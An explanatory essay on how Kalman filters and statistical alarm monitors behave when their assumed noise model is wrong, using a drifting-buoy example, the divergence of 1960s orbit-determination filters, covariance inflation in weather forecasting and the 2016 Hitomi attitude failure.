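# Estimators and safety monitors whose assumed noise is wrong

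## Estimators, monitors and the errors they assume

An estimator is a procedure that infers a hidden quantity, which engineers call the state, from noisy measurements. Navigation software infers a spacecraft's position from radio ranges, and tracking software in a car infers the speed of the vehicle ahead from a series of sensor readings. A monitor scores incoming data and raises an alarm when the score is too high. Many machines run both, since an estimator predicts the next reading and a monitor can score how far the actual reading falls from that prediction.

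Estimators and monitors both depend on an error model, which is the assumed distribution of errors in the measurements and the predicted motion, including how those errors depend on one another. A miss of 30 metres is alarming if errors are usually around 3 metres, but routine if they are usually around 50. The error model is misspecified when it differs from the process that produces the data. In an estimator, misspecification damages both the estimate and its reported accuracy, because the estimator uses the error model to calculate both.

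The Kalman filter is the most widely used estimator. Anderson and Moore, in *Optimal Filtering* (1979), trace it to the late 1950s and early 1960s, when engineers needed to handle signals whose statistics change with time. The older theory of Wiener and Kolmogorov could not handle such signals.

### The filter in one dimension

A buoy drifts along a channel. Each minute, the water moves it by a random amount with mean zero and variance q, and a receiver measures its position with a random error of mean zero and variance r. The filter carries forward two numbers: an estimate of the position and the claimed variance P, which is the variance it computes for the error in that estimate. In one dimension, the cycle that Durrant-Whyte (2001) describes in *Introduction to Estimation and the Kalman Filter* reduces to four steps.

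1. Predict. The drift has mean zero, so the predicted position is the old estimate. The variance grows to M = P + q.
2. Form the innovation, which is the reading minus the prediction. Errors in the prediction and in the receiver both enter it, so its claimed variance is S = M + r.
3. Compute the gain, K = M / (M + r), the weight that the new reading will get.
4. Update. The new estimate is the prediction plus K times the innovation, and the claimed variance falls to P = (1 − K)M.

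The new estimate is a weighted average of the prediction and the reading, so it lies between them. The gain moves towards 0 as the receiver gets noisier (larger r) and towards 1 as the buoy drifts faster (larger q).

With q = r = 1, in square metres, and a starting P of 1, the gain is 2/3 in the first minute, 5/8 in the second and 13/21 in the third, by which time it has almost stopped changing. At the fixed point, M satisfies M² = qM + qr, so M is the golden ratio, 1.618. The steady gain is then 1.618/2.618 = 0.618. The claimed variance after the update is also 0.618, because (1 − K)M always equals Kr and r is 1 here. With this gain, a prediction of 10 metres and a reading of 12 give a new estimate of 11.24. Using each reading alone as the estimate would give an error variance of 1, so the filter removes a little over a third of it.

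The gain depends on q and r only through their ratio. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) uses the same steady-state condition and finds that the gain approaches the square root of q/r when the ratio is small. If a designer gets a small ratio wrong by a factor of four, the gain is therefore off by a factor of only about two.

The claimed variance P depends only on q and r, because none of the formulas for M, K and P contains a reading. P therefore stays at 0.618 even if the receiver breaks. Anderson and Moore point out that an engineer can compute the gain and the error variance before the filter runs.

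Suppose the receiver's true error variance is 4 and the designer has entered 1. With the gain fixed at 0.618, the filter's actual error variance settles at 1.96, about a quarter higher than the 1.56 it would have reached with the correct r. The variance the filter computes for itself is 0.618, which is too small by a factor of more than three. Other mismatches are much worse, and the actual error can grow far beyond the computed one, sometimes without bound, which engineers call divergence.

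### What the optimum depends on

The Kalman filter is the optimal estimator under fairly strict conditions, which Or (2025) lists in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*. The equations for motion and measurement are linear and correct. The motion and measurement noises are Gaussian with mean zero, independent over time, and independent of each other and of the initial error. The variances entered in the filter are the true ones. The estimate is then the mean of the state given all the readings so far, and no other function of the readings, linear or nonlinear, has a smaller mean squared error.

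Much of this still holds if the noise is not Gaussian. Anderson and Moore prove that the filter still has the smallest error variance within a class of linear filters, provided the noises have mean zero, the stated variances and no correlation. The claimed variance also stays correct as an average over all possible runs. They note that the proof does not establish overall optimality. Suppose, for example, that 99 receiver readings in a hundred have error variance 0.5 and the remaining one has 50.5. The overall variance is still 1, so the filter's gain is still 0.618. A reading 15 metres from the prediction is almost certainly one of the bad ones, yet it moves the estimate more than 9 metres. A nonlinear rule that discarded such readings would do better.

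The accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on the variances being correct and the errors being independent over time. The Gaussian shape matters less for the estimate than people tend to assume, but it matters a good deal for alarms.

### Testing a filter on its innovations

If the error model is right, the innovations have mean zero and the variance S that the filter computes for them, and they are white, meaning that each is uncorrelated with all earlier ones. These properties can be checked in operation because the innovations are available, even though the true state is not.

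The usual statistic is the normalised innovation squared (NIS), which is the squared innovation divided by its claimed variance. In the example above, the innovation was 2 metres and S was 2.618, so the NIS was 4/2.618, or about 1.5. With several sensors, the innovation is a vector ν, S is a matrix, and the NIS is νᵀS⁻¹ν. For a correct linear-Gaussian filter, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of measured quantities. This is the distribution of the sum of m squared independent standard normal variables, and its mean is m. With one measured quantity, 95 per cent of values fall below 3.84.

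A related statistic, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), divides the squared error in the state estimate by the estimator's reported variance. It measures the error that matters most, but calculating it requires the true state. Chen, Biggie and colleagues (2023) note in *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* that this limits its use to simulation or trials with an external reference system.

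A single NIS value is weak evidence of whether a filter is right, so engineers average many. Durrant-Whyte works through an example with 100 innovations from a single run with one sensor. If the filter is right, the average NIS has a 95 per cent probability of lying between 0.74 and 1.30. If the average is above that interval, the assumed noise is too low and the filter is what Chen and colleagues call optimistic; if it is below, the assumed noise is too high and the filter is pessimistic. The buoy filter with r = 1 instead of 4 has an average NIS of 2.66, so 100 readings would normally be more than enough to show that r is wrong.

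The chi-square test on the average NIS can miss wrong noise variances. Suppose the designer enters q = 1.88 and r = 0.47 when both are really 1. The gain is then 0.83. The filter computes an innovation variance of 2.74, which matches the actual one, so the average NIS is 1 and the test detects no problem. But the filter computes an error variance of 0.39, while the actual error variance is 0.74. Chen and colleagues give a larger example, a simulated particle moving in a plane, with two process-noise intensities and two measurement-noise intensities to choose. They entered values far from the truth, one of them almost three times too large. Across 100 simulated runs the mean NIS was still 2, exactly as for the correct filter, and only the spread of the NIS values differed.

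Testing whether a filter's innovations are white helps detect wrong noise assumptions. In the mistuned buoy filter, each innovation has a correlation of −0.19 with the one before. Durrant-Whyte gives approximate 95 per cent bounds of ±2/√N for a white sequence, which is ±0.2 for 100 readings and ±0.09 for 500, so the test would probably miss this fault in 100 readings and detect it in 500. He also remarks that tuning and validating a filter takes an order of magnitude more time than writing it.

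Or describes a subtler problem caused by gating. Most working trackers discard any reading whose NIS is above some limit, called the gate, to protect against wild measurements. This cuts off the tail of the distribution, so the NIS values of the accepted readings no longer follow a chi-square distribution. For the buoy with a gate at 3.84, their mean is 0.76 when everything in the model is correct. An engineer who compares that with 1 will conclude that the assumed noise is too high and lower it. This narrows the gate, so the tracker rejects more good readings. Or's remedy is to compare the measured mean with the mean expected after gating.

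The NIS is the square of the innovation's Mahalanobis distance from zero. The Mahalanobis distance, a general statistical measure, is the distance of a point from a mean, scaled by the assumed covariance. In one dimension, it is the number of standard deviations between the point and the mean. In more dimensions, it also accounts for correlation. Suppose two quantities each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the same Euclidean distance from the origin, but their Mahalanobis distances from it are 1.03 and 4.47, because the two quantities rarely move in opposite directions. Detectors built on neural-network features use the same distance, with a mean and covariance fitted to the features of familiar inputs.

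### Where to put the alarm threshold

A monitor raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags. The nominal rate is the false-positive rate the designer set the threshold to give, and the realised rate is the false-positive rate in use.

A designer can choose the threshold from an assumed distribution. If the NIS of a healthy buoy receiver is chi-square with one degree of freedom, a threshold of 3.84 flags 5 per cent of healthy readings and one of 10.83 flags one in a thousand. This method needs no data and allows very small nominal rates, but the actual rate matches the nominal one only if the assumed distribution is right. In the filter with r = 1 in place of 4, innovations tend to be larger than the model predicts, and the threshold of 3.84 flags 23 per cent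 of healthy readings. At one reading a minute, that is about 330 false alarms a day where the designer expected 72.

The threshold can instead be set at a quantile of scores from calibration data, which are cases set aside for the purpose. With scores from 99 harmless cases, the threshold is the 95th when they are sorted from lowest to highest. A new harmless score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and it exceeds the threshold in only five of them, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent. In general, for n calibration scores and a nominal false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This holds whatever the shape of the noise, and even if the filter that produced the scores is wrong.

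The argument does require exchangeability, which means that swapping calibration cases with new cases would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this assumption, but successive readings from a drifting process often violate it. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set of 99 cases can easily give an actual false-alarm rate of 3 or 8 per cent. Smaller rates require more calibration cases, and a rate of one false alarm in a thousand requires at least 999.

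Researchers often compare monitors by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require a fixed threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. If a fault in the buoy's receiver quadruples the variance of the innovations, the NIS has an AUROC of 0.70, and a threshold of 3.84 catches 33 per cent of faulty readings.

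A good AUROC is no evidence that a threshold is set correctly, because the AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. If the claimed variance S is too small by a factor of 2.66, every score, harmful or harmless, rises by that factor. The AUROC stays at 0.70, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold rises from 5 to 23 per cent.

### How an error model can be wrong

Six kinds of misspecification account for most problems in practice. The table applies each to the buoy filter designed for q = r = 1, whose nominal error variance is 0.62 and whose NIS should average 1. The figures follow from the filter equations with the gain held at 0.618.

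| Kind | Example | Mean squared error | Mean NIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The receiver's error variance is 4, not 1 | 1.96 | 2.66 |
| Bias | Every reading is 1 metre too far downstream | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| Tail shape | One reading in 100 has error variance 50.5, the others 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Dependence over time | Successive receiver errors have a correlation of 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.53 |
| Dependence on the state | The error variance is 0.25 in open water and 4 under cliffs | 0.28 to 1.96 | 0.59 to 2.66 |
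| Change after deployment | The error variance is 1 at installation and 4 once salt coats the antenna | 0.62, later 1.96 | 1.00, later 2.66 |

An error in the size of the assumed noise is the easiest to find because it moves the mean NIS in the expected direction. No test on the innovations can recover the constant receiver bias. Within a few minutes the estimate has shifted downstream with the receiver's readings, so the prediction carries the same 1 metre offset as the reading, and the offset cancels in the innovation. Only an independent source of truth will reveal the bias. A bias in the motion does affect the innovations, and an unmodelled current of 1 metre a minute doubles the mean NIS. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) interprets a high average NIS as a sign of either optimism or significant bias, and the two cannot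 be distinguished from the average alone.

Heavy tails don't change either average, but they cause more false alarms at strict thresholds. With the noise in the table, the threshold meant to flag one healthy reading in a thousand flags about seven. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) explicitly assumes no outliers when it states what a consistent filter should satisfy.

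Correlated noise is probably the worst entry. The actual error is already 1.8 times the claimed one, but the mean NIS of 0.53 is what a pessimistic filter would show, so by the usual rule the engineer should lower the assumed noise. Scaling q and r down together until the NIS averages 1 would leave the estimates unchanged and cut the claimed variance to 0.33, a third of the actual variance. The whiteness test does detect the problem, because successive innovations have a correlation of 0.37.

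Averaging errors over open water and cliffs together can hide their dependence on the state. Errors that depend on the state also tend to be correlated over time. Chen and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that errors in a model of the motion or the measurement act like noise with both properties, even when the system is linear.

Inertial sensors are the standard example of noise that changes after deployment. Engineers commonly measure a sensor's noise in the laboratory and treat it as fixed, but an inertial sensor's biases shift with temperature, and the laboratory does not reproduce field temperatures. Calibration data do not protect against this, because scores from before and after the change are not exchangeable. On the buoy, a threshold near 3.84 flags 23 per cent of healthy readings once salt has coated the antenna, whether the designer took the threshold from a chi-square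 table or from a thousand readings on the day of installation.

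## How orbit-determination filters diverged

Engineers began using the Kalman filter to track spacecraft in the early 1960s and soon found that it could diverge. In *Study to Investigate the Stability in Orbit Determination*, Sherman (1965) reported on a year of work for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center on the filter's stability in this use. Schlee, Standish and Toda (1967) wrote about the problem in *Divergence in the Kalman Filter*. In *Adaptive filtering*, Jazwinski (1969) was still working on ways to prevent the divergence observed in orbit determination.

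The typical failure starts with a model of motion that looks nearly perfect. Gravity determines most of a spacecraft's path, so a designer is tempted to set the process noise to zero or close to it. Each reading then lowers the variance the filter computes, and almost nothing raises it. The gain falls towards zero, until new readings hardly move the estimate. Anderson and Moore describe this as old data saturating the filter. They say the filter has "learned the wrong state" if its estimate has settled far from the truth.

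Small forces that the model omits keep pushing the spacecraft off its predicted path. In *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters* (1970), written at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Nishimura lists solar pressure, meteoroid impacts and fuel leakage, acting over a flight to Mars of about 200 days. The tracking data also contain errors from unstable oscillators, the ionosphere, the receiver and the rounding of the counter. Nishimura considers the statistics of any one of these sources rather difficult to determine.

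Anderson and Moore associate divergence with low process noise, biases, and motion that does not tend to return to a resting point. In their view, model errors cause it more often than arithmetic errors do.

### The actual variance beside the claimed one

An engineer can calculate how wrong a filter will be, provided that he is willing to suppose what the truth is. Let q and r be the true noise variances of the drifting buoy, and let q̂ and r̂ be the values that the designer enters. Let e be the error in the current estimate, meaning the true position minus the estimated one. In the next minute the water moves the buoy by w, so the error in the prediction is e + w. The receiver then gives a reading with error v, and the filter moves its estimate by K times the innovation. The new error is

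(1 − K)(e + w) − Kv.

The three errors e, w and v are independent, so their variances add. Writing V for the actual variance after an update,

V_new = (1 − K)²(V + q) + K²r.

The filter's own formula for the claimed variance, P_new = (1 − K)M, can take the same form:

P_new = (1 − K)²(P + q̂) + K²r̂.

Both lines use the same K, which the filter computes from q̂ and r̂ alone. The true variances appear only in the first line, which the filter never evaluates. For a state with several components, the actual covariance follows V_new = (I − KH)(FVFᵀ + Q)(I − KH)ᵀ + KRKᵀ, where F is the matrix that carries the state forward and H is the matrix that turns the state into readings.

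In 1966, Heffes extended earlier work on wrong starting covariances to wrong noise covariances. Price derived a linear recursion that also allows for errors in the dynamics in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter* (1968). Because the recursion needs no data, engineers can run it before launch. Anderson and Moore suggest using it for sensitivity studies, such as finding how much accuracy a filter loses if a parameter varies by 10 per cent around its nominal value.

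### A filter that lags and a filter that stops

Suppose the true variances are q = r = 1, but the designer believes that the water is calm and enters q̂ = 0.01, with r̂ = 1. The steady-state condition is now M² = 0.01M + 0.01, which gives M = 0.105, a gain of 0.095 and a claimed variance of 0.095. The actual variance settles where V_new equals V:

V = [(1 − K)²q + K²r] / [1 − (1 − K)²] = 0.828 / 0.181 = 4.57.

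The actual variance is 48 times the claimed one and more than four times what the designer would get by using each raw reading as the estimate. Because the gain is so low, the estimate is roughly an average of the last ten or so readings, and the buoy has moved a good deal since the oldest of them. The fault is detectable from the innovations. Their actual variance is 4.57 + 1 + 1 = 6.57 and the claimed one is 1.105, so the mean NIS is about 5.9. As a result, the threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of healthy readings flags 42 per cent.

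The second example is closer to the orbit problem. The designer enters q̂ = 0, as if the buoy were moored, while it really drifts very slowly, with q = 0.01. If the claimed variance starts at 1, the gain at reading n is 1/(n + 1), and so is the claimed variance after it. The estimate is then the plain average of all the readings so far, with the starting guess counted as one more reading. That would be the right thing to do for a moored buoy. For a drifting one, it gives a reading from last week the same weight as the latest. Repeating the recursion n times, with an actual starting variance of 1, gives

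V = 1/(n + 1) + q·n(2n + 1) / [6(n + 1)].

The first term is the variance the filter computes. The second comes from the drift and grows as qn/3 for large n. Anderson and Moore use this system as their example of divergence.

| Readings | Gain and claimed variance | Actual variance | Mean NIS of the latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.34 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
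| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 33 | 34 |

At one reading a minute, the last row represents a week of readings. By then the filter computes a standard error of 1 centimetre, but the actual standard error is nearly 6 metres. With the correct q, the variance would have fallen to 0.095 and stayed there. The fault eventually shows in the innovations, but slowly. Over the first 100 readings the NIS averages 1.17, which is within the 95 per cent interval for a correct filter, even though the actual variance is by then more than 30 times the computed one.

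A steady current causes a larger error than random drift. If the model omits a current of only 1 centimetre a minute, the average of the readings lags behind the buoy by about half the distance it has travelled, or about 50 metres after the same week.

### When added process noise is a cure

*Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) demonstrates both "true" and "apparent" divergence on a simple one-dimensional system. True divergence usually means that the actual error grows without bound, and apparent divergence usually means that it levels off well above the claimed error. The buoy with q̂ = 0.01 shows apparent divergence, and the buoy with q̂ = 0 shows true divergence.

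The standard remedy is to enter more process noise than the designer thinks is present. Fitzgerald's main warning is that this may not correct the divergence. It works for the slowly drifting buoy, and the entered value needn't be close to the true one. With q̂ = 0.001, a tenth of the real value, the gain settles at 0.031 and the actual variance at 0.17. The actual variance is still more than five times the claimed variance, but it no longer grows.

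Such a small change is enough because each cycle multiplies the old error by 1 − K, where K is the gain. If the gain settles at any value above zero, old errors fade and the actual variance converges. If the gain tends to zero, as it does with q̂ = 0, the multiplier approaches 1 and the drift accumulates faster than the filter removes it.

Sangsuk-Iam and Bullock (1990), in *Analysis of discrete-time Kalman filtering under incorrect noise covariances*, studied when a filter's actual error covariance converges or diverges if its assumed noise covariances are wrong. With several state components, the multiplier 1 − K becomes the matrix (I − KH)F. If repeated multiplication by this matrix, once it has settled, shrinks every error to zero, the actual covariance converges whatever the true noise covariances are. Which state components the designer adds noise to therefore matters more than how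 much they add.

A filter might estimate a spacecraft's position and speed along a line from measurements of position alone. The speed varies randomly, but the designer models it as constant. Adding process noise only to the position keeps the position gain above zero, but the speed gain still falls to zero. The speed estimate then stops changing, and its error makes the position estimate drift from the true position. Adding the noise to the speed instead keeps both gains above zero, because uncertainty about speed becomes uncertainty about position one step later.

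Adding sensors doesn't necessarily prevent divergence. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Modeling Errors on Distributed Continuous-time Filtering*, examine networks in which each sensor runs a filter and shares its estimates with its neighbours. They find that an incorrect process-noise covariance can make the estimation error diverge even if the motion model is accurate, however strongly each filter adjusts its estimates towards its neighbours'.

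Wrong dynamics are harder to repair than wrong noise variances. Suppose the designer's model includes a nonexistent weak spring that pulls the buoy 1 per cent of the way back to a marker each minute. When the buoy is at distance x from the marker, the filter's prediction error contains an extra term of 0.01x. Even with the noise variances q = r = 1 entered correctly, the filter places a buoy that is 1 kilometre from the marker about 6 metres too close to it, while claiming a standard error of 0.8 metres. Raising the assumed variance q̂ until the gain reaches 0.9 cuts the offset to about 1 metre, but the offset is still proportional to x, which can grow without limit.

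Under Price's conditions for a bounded error, the part of the recursion that carries old error forward must be asymptotically stable, meaning that it shrinks any error toward zero over time, and the terms that add new error must stay bounded. The buoy with the imaginary spring fails the second condition. Anderson and Moore conclude more generally that if any parameter might be wrong, a guaranteed bound almost always requires the real system to be asymptotically stable. They call this a severe constraint, and it certainly is for orbits, because a nudged spacecraft does not return to its old path.

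Adding process noise also doesn't help when a receiver's zero point wanders without limit, because the higher gain makes the estimate follow the faulty readings more closely. Anderson and Moore mention attempts to work out systematically how much noise to add, and they relay a pessimistic assessment of how well these have worked. The alternatives they list include adjusting the process noise during operation based on the innovations, using only readings from a fixed recent period, and setting a minimum gain.

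### The conservative bound

A designer who doesn't know the noise can still trust the claimed variance as an upper bound in one situation. The dynamics and the description of what the sensors measure must be correct, and the noises must be independent over time and of each other. Then, as long as the designer doesn't understate the process noise, the measurement noise or the initial uncertainty, the actual variance never exceeds the claimed one. Anderson and Moore associate this result with Heffes and Nishimura.

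The proof takes a few lines. Subtract the recursion for V from the recursion for P, and write D = P − V for the difference:

D_new = (1 − K)²[D + (q̂ − q)] + K²(r̂ − r).

At the start, D is at least zero because the designer has not understated the initial uncertainty. The differences q̂ − q and r̂ − r are also at least zero, and the squares cannot be negative. So D_new is at least zero, and the same argument applies to every later step. The proof works for any gain, as long as both recursions use the same one. If the designer instead understates all three quantities, the inequalities reverse and the claimed variance is never larger than the actual one.

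With several components, the factors on either side become a matrix and its transpose, and "at least zero" becomes "positive semidefinite", which means that the difference gives no weighted sum of the components a negative variance. The assumptions must also hold in this stronger sense, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose two disturbances each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the designer enters two independent disturbances of variance 1.5. Each variance is overstated, but the sum of the disturbances has a true variance of 3.8 and an assumed variance of 3, so the result no longer applies. If the two entered variances are equal, each would have to be at least 1.9.

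The guarantee also fails when errors are correlated over time. In the earlier example of a receiver whose successive errors had a correlation of 0.9, every noise variance given to the filter was correct, but the actual variance of the estimate was 1.8 times the variance the filter computed.

### What overstating the noise costs

Overstating q preserves the bound but makes the estimate less accurate. Suppose the first example is reversed, so that the water is calm (q = 0.01) and the designer enters q̂ = 1. The filter computes an error variance of 0.618 and the actual variance is 0.449, so the bound holds, but the correct filter would have reached 0.095. Overstating q by a factor of 100 has multiplied the error variance by almost five. In the first example, understating q by the same factor multiplied the error variance by more than seven and also made the computed variance lower than the actual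 one.

For the buoy, the loss from assuming too much process noise is also bounded. As q̂ grows, the gain approaches 1 and the filter repeats the latest reading, whose error variance is r. The loss from understating q is unbounded, as the second example showed. This difference is probably the best practical argument for erring toward too much process noise.

A designer might instead overstate the measurement noise, entering q̂ = 1 and r̂ = 100 when both true variances are 1. The ratio q̂/r̂ is 0.01, as in the first example, so the gain is again 0.095. The filter therefore makes the same poor estimates from the same readings, and their actual variance is again 4.57. Only the reported variance changes, from 0.095 to 9.5. It is now a conservative bound on the actual variance, but the estimate of the buoy's position is no more accurate.

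In Nishimura's example, a spacecraft cruises at constant speed along a straight line while a station measures its range. He computes the actual variance of the position estimate when the designer assumes the wrong variance for the initial speed. Assuming either ten times the true value or half of it raises the actual variance well above the optimum for a time, because the gain is badly matched to the early data. He highlights the half-value case to show how poorly a filter can behave after an optimistic choice. The filter is less sensitive to the assumed variance of the initial position. For the measurement noise, he reports very poor behaviour at both ten times the true value and half of it.

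A designer who knows only an upper limit on the noise can design the filter for that limit. The filter's actual error variance will then be no larger than the variance it calculates, for every noise level below the limit. Anderson and Moore describe this as a worst-case design in some sense. The method bounds the error of one particular filter, whereas a minimax filter is the one with the smallest worst-case error.

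### Inflating the covariance in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters face the same problem on a far larger scale. They estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining a numerical model with new observations, a procedure called data assimilation. They typically have to estimate around a billion variables from around ten million observations within three to six hours (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences*, 2017). The observations alone cannot determine the state, so the model has to fill the gaps. The model's errors come from uncertain parameters, the numerical scheme, and processes too small for its grid, such as individual gusts. Carrassi and colleagues note that treating all these errors as random noise is convenient but in many cases questionable.

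No computer can store a covariance matrix with a billion rows, so many forecasting systems use an ensemble Kalman filter. It runs the model from dozens or hundreds of slightly different starting states and uses the spread of the results as its estimate of uncertainty. The spread tends to be too small, partly because the runs share the same model errors and partly because there are so few of them. Without correction, the runs cluster more tightly around their own forecast and the filter gives new observations less weight, much as the orbit filters did with tracking data. The common remedy is covariance inflation. In each cycle the forecaster multiplies the spread by a factor slightly above 1, or adds random perturbations to the runs, which amounts to adding process noise.

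The method of multiplying the variance is older than ensemble filters. Anderson and Moore describe a filter that gives old readings exponentially less weight than recent ones by multiplying the variance carried forward at each step by a constant greater than 1. They show that this has the same effect as adding process noise in proportion to the filter's current computed variance.

For the buoy with q̂ = 0, inflating the variance by a factor of λ makes the gain settle at 1 − 1/λ instead of falling to zero. If the true q is 0.01, then with λ = 1.10 the filter reports a variance of 0.091 and the actual variance is 0.095, almost the lowest that any filter could achieve here. With λ = 1.01 it reports 0.0099 and the actual variance is 0.50. Inflation keeps the actual variance from growing without limit in both cases, but the reported variance is accurate only if the factor is well chosen, and nothing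 inside the filter indicates which factor is right.

### A long-run bound for nonlinear filters

The recursions above apply only to linear systems, and real orbits are nonlinear. González, Akyıldız and colleagues (2026), in *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering Under Model Misspecification*, prove a bound for more general filters, which produce a probability distribution for the state instead of an estimate and a variance. They compare two filters that receive the same readings and use the same, correct sensor model, but only one of them uses the true dynamics.

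Their measure of disagreement is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. In the long run, the average distance between the two filters is at most

ε / (1 − C).

Here ε is the largest error that the wrong dynamics can introduce in a single step. It is the maximum distance, over all starting distributions and all times, between the one-step predictions of the true and the wrong dynamics when both start from the same distribution.

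The other constant, C, is the largest fraction of a disagreement that can remain after one cycle of prediction and update. Prediction can never increase the distance, and randomness in the motion often reduces it. An informative reading usually reduces it too, because it pulls both filters towards the same place. If a_t is the average distance after step t, then a_t is at most C·a_{t−1} + ε, and repeating this inequality gives a geometric series whose sum is ε/(1 − C).

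The theorem has two conditions besides the correct sensor model: C must be below 1, and no update may increase the distance on average. The second condition can fail because applying the same reading to two different predictions can push them further apart. In general, an update can as much as double the average distance. González and colleagues prove that for one-dimensional Gaussian predictions the condition holds whenever the wrong filter's predicted variance is at least as large as the true one, whatever the two means are. If the wrong filter is overconfident, the condition can fail. In one of their examples, the true prediction has mean 0 and variance 1, the sensor noise has variance 1, and the wrong prediction has mean 2. If the wrong prediction's variance is 2, the update reduces the distance by 0.26 on average. If it is 0.1, the update increases the average distance by 0.004, a tiny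 amount that still violates the condition.

With ε = 0.02 and C = 0.9, the bound is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. Averaged over possible histories of readings, the two filters' probabilities for any given event eventually differ by at most 0.2. This is somewhat useful for judging whether the buoy is in the left or right half of the channel, but nearly useless for an event with a probability of 1 per cent. The bound is also sensitive to C. At C = 0.98 it reaches 1, a bound that any two distributions satisfy, so the result is informative only if ε + C is less than 1.

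For the buoy, an ε of 0.02 corresponds to an unmodelled current of 5 centimetres a minute when q = r = 1. The two filters then have the same variances, so the condition on updates holds. In the worst case, prediction does not bring the filters closer together, but each reading cuts the distance between them to about 0.62 of its previous value. The bound on their long-run distance is therefore 0.02/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.05. This is about three times the actual distance of 0.016, which is reasonably close for such a general result.

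The theorem describes dynamics that are slightly wrong all the time, so it is much less useful for the failures of the 1960s. In the first buoy example, where the designer entered 0.01 for a process noise of 1, ε is about 0.8. In the second, ε is 1, the largest possible value, because a model with no process noise predicts a single point from a known position, and the real buoy almost never lands exactly there. The bound is then at least 1 whatever C is.

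Total variation also ignores the size of an error. Two distributions can differ by only 0.02 because one puts 2 per cent of its probability very far from the other, so a small total variation distance does not guarantee a small mean squared error. C is also difficult to obtain in practice. González and colleagues suggest checking the update condition numerically when both models are available, but an engineer using the wrong model does not have the true one to compare it with. They leave verifying the condition for broader classes of nonlinear models to future work.

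The theorem's largest limitation is its assumption that the filter has the exact distribution of the measurement errors. It does not cover a wrong r, a constant offset, heavy tails, or errors that persist from one reading to the next. The bound therefore applies to none of the six examples in the earlier table of misspecified buoy filters, since all of them were receiver faults.

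## The losses of Hitomi and Schiaparelli

In 2016 the Japanese and European space agencies each lost a spacecraft after its software miscalculated its attitude, the direction it was pointing. Spacecraft usually estimate attitude by adding up the rates of turn that gyroscopes measure many times a second. Any constant bias in the gyroscopes adds up too, so the software needs another sensor to correct the estimate from time to time. On both spacecraft such a sensor was working and contradicted the estimate, but the software kept using the estimate.

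### Hitomi's gyroscope bias

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne X-ray observatory, on 17 February 2016. An onboard Kalman filter estimated the spacecraft's attitude and gyroscope bias by combining data from the gyroscopes and a star tracker, a camera that works out attitude from the positions of stars. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) uses telemetry and simulation to reconstruct how that filter failed on 26 March.

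Early that morning Hitomi turned towards a new target, and the Earth blocked the tracker's view of the stars for about 40 minutes. At 04:10 Japanese time the tracker picked up stars again and the filter reset. The designers had given the filter a high gain after each reset so that it would settle quickly and leave more time for observation, but this also made the bias estimate jump briefly to a large value. The same thing had happened after earlier manoeuvres, and each time steady star-tracker readings had brought the estimate back down. On 26 March the tracker lost the stars again almost at once. With no readings to correct it, the bias estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour, compared with an original bias of 0.3.

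The software corrected the gyroscope readings for this supposed bias, so the satellite appeared to be rotating when it was not. To stop the apparent rotation, the control software changed the speed of the reaction wheels, the flywheels that turn the satellite, and Hitomi began to rotate at about 22 degrees an hour.

The star tracker was working again by 04:14, but the software ignored any reading more than 1 degree away from its own estimate. An error growing at 21.7 degrees an hour reaches that limit in less than three minutes, so the software rejected every later reading. JAXA explains that star-tracker readings were sometimes noisy and that the gyroscopes were fairly accurate without them. The designers expected ground staff to deal with anything else.

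### How gating locks in an error

The 1-degree rule is a simple form of gating, which discards readings too far from the prediction. *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019), a US Navy report for safety engineers, describes the usual version, which sets a chi-square limit on the NIS. With one sensor, a limit of 9 rejects any innovation more than three claimed standard deviations from zero. If the claimed variance is right and the noise is Gaussian, this three-sigma gate rejects 0.3 per cent of valid readings.

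If the claimed variance is too small, the gate is too narrow. The buoy filter whose designer entered a process noise of 0.01 instead of 1 has a claimed innovation variance of 1.105 and an actual one of 6.57. Its three-sigma gate is at 3.15 metres, but the innovations' actual standard deviation is 2.56 metres, so the gate at first rejects about 22 per cent of valid readings.

The rejections then make the estimate worse, because the largest innovations would have corrected it most. After the overconfident filter rejects a valid reading, the chance that it also rejects the next one is about 61 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for the correct filter. When the correct filter skips an update, its computed variance grows by 1 and its gate widens from 4.85 to 5.71 metres. The overconfident filter's computed variance grows by only 0.01 and its gate widens from 3.15 to 3.17 metres, although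 the buoy drifts just as fast.

Random drift will sometimes carry the buoy back within the gate, but a steady current won't. Suppose the model also omits a current of half a metre a minute. An hour after the filter starts rejecting every measurement, the current has carried the buoy another 30 metres away, but the gate has widened only to 3.9 metres and the filter still reports a standard error of about 0.8 metres. The gap grows in proportion to time and the gate only in proportion to the square root of time, so the filter never recovers, a failure called lockout.

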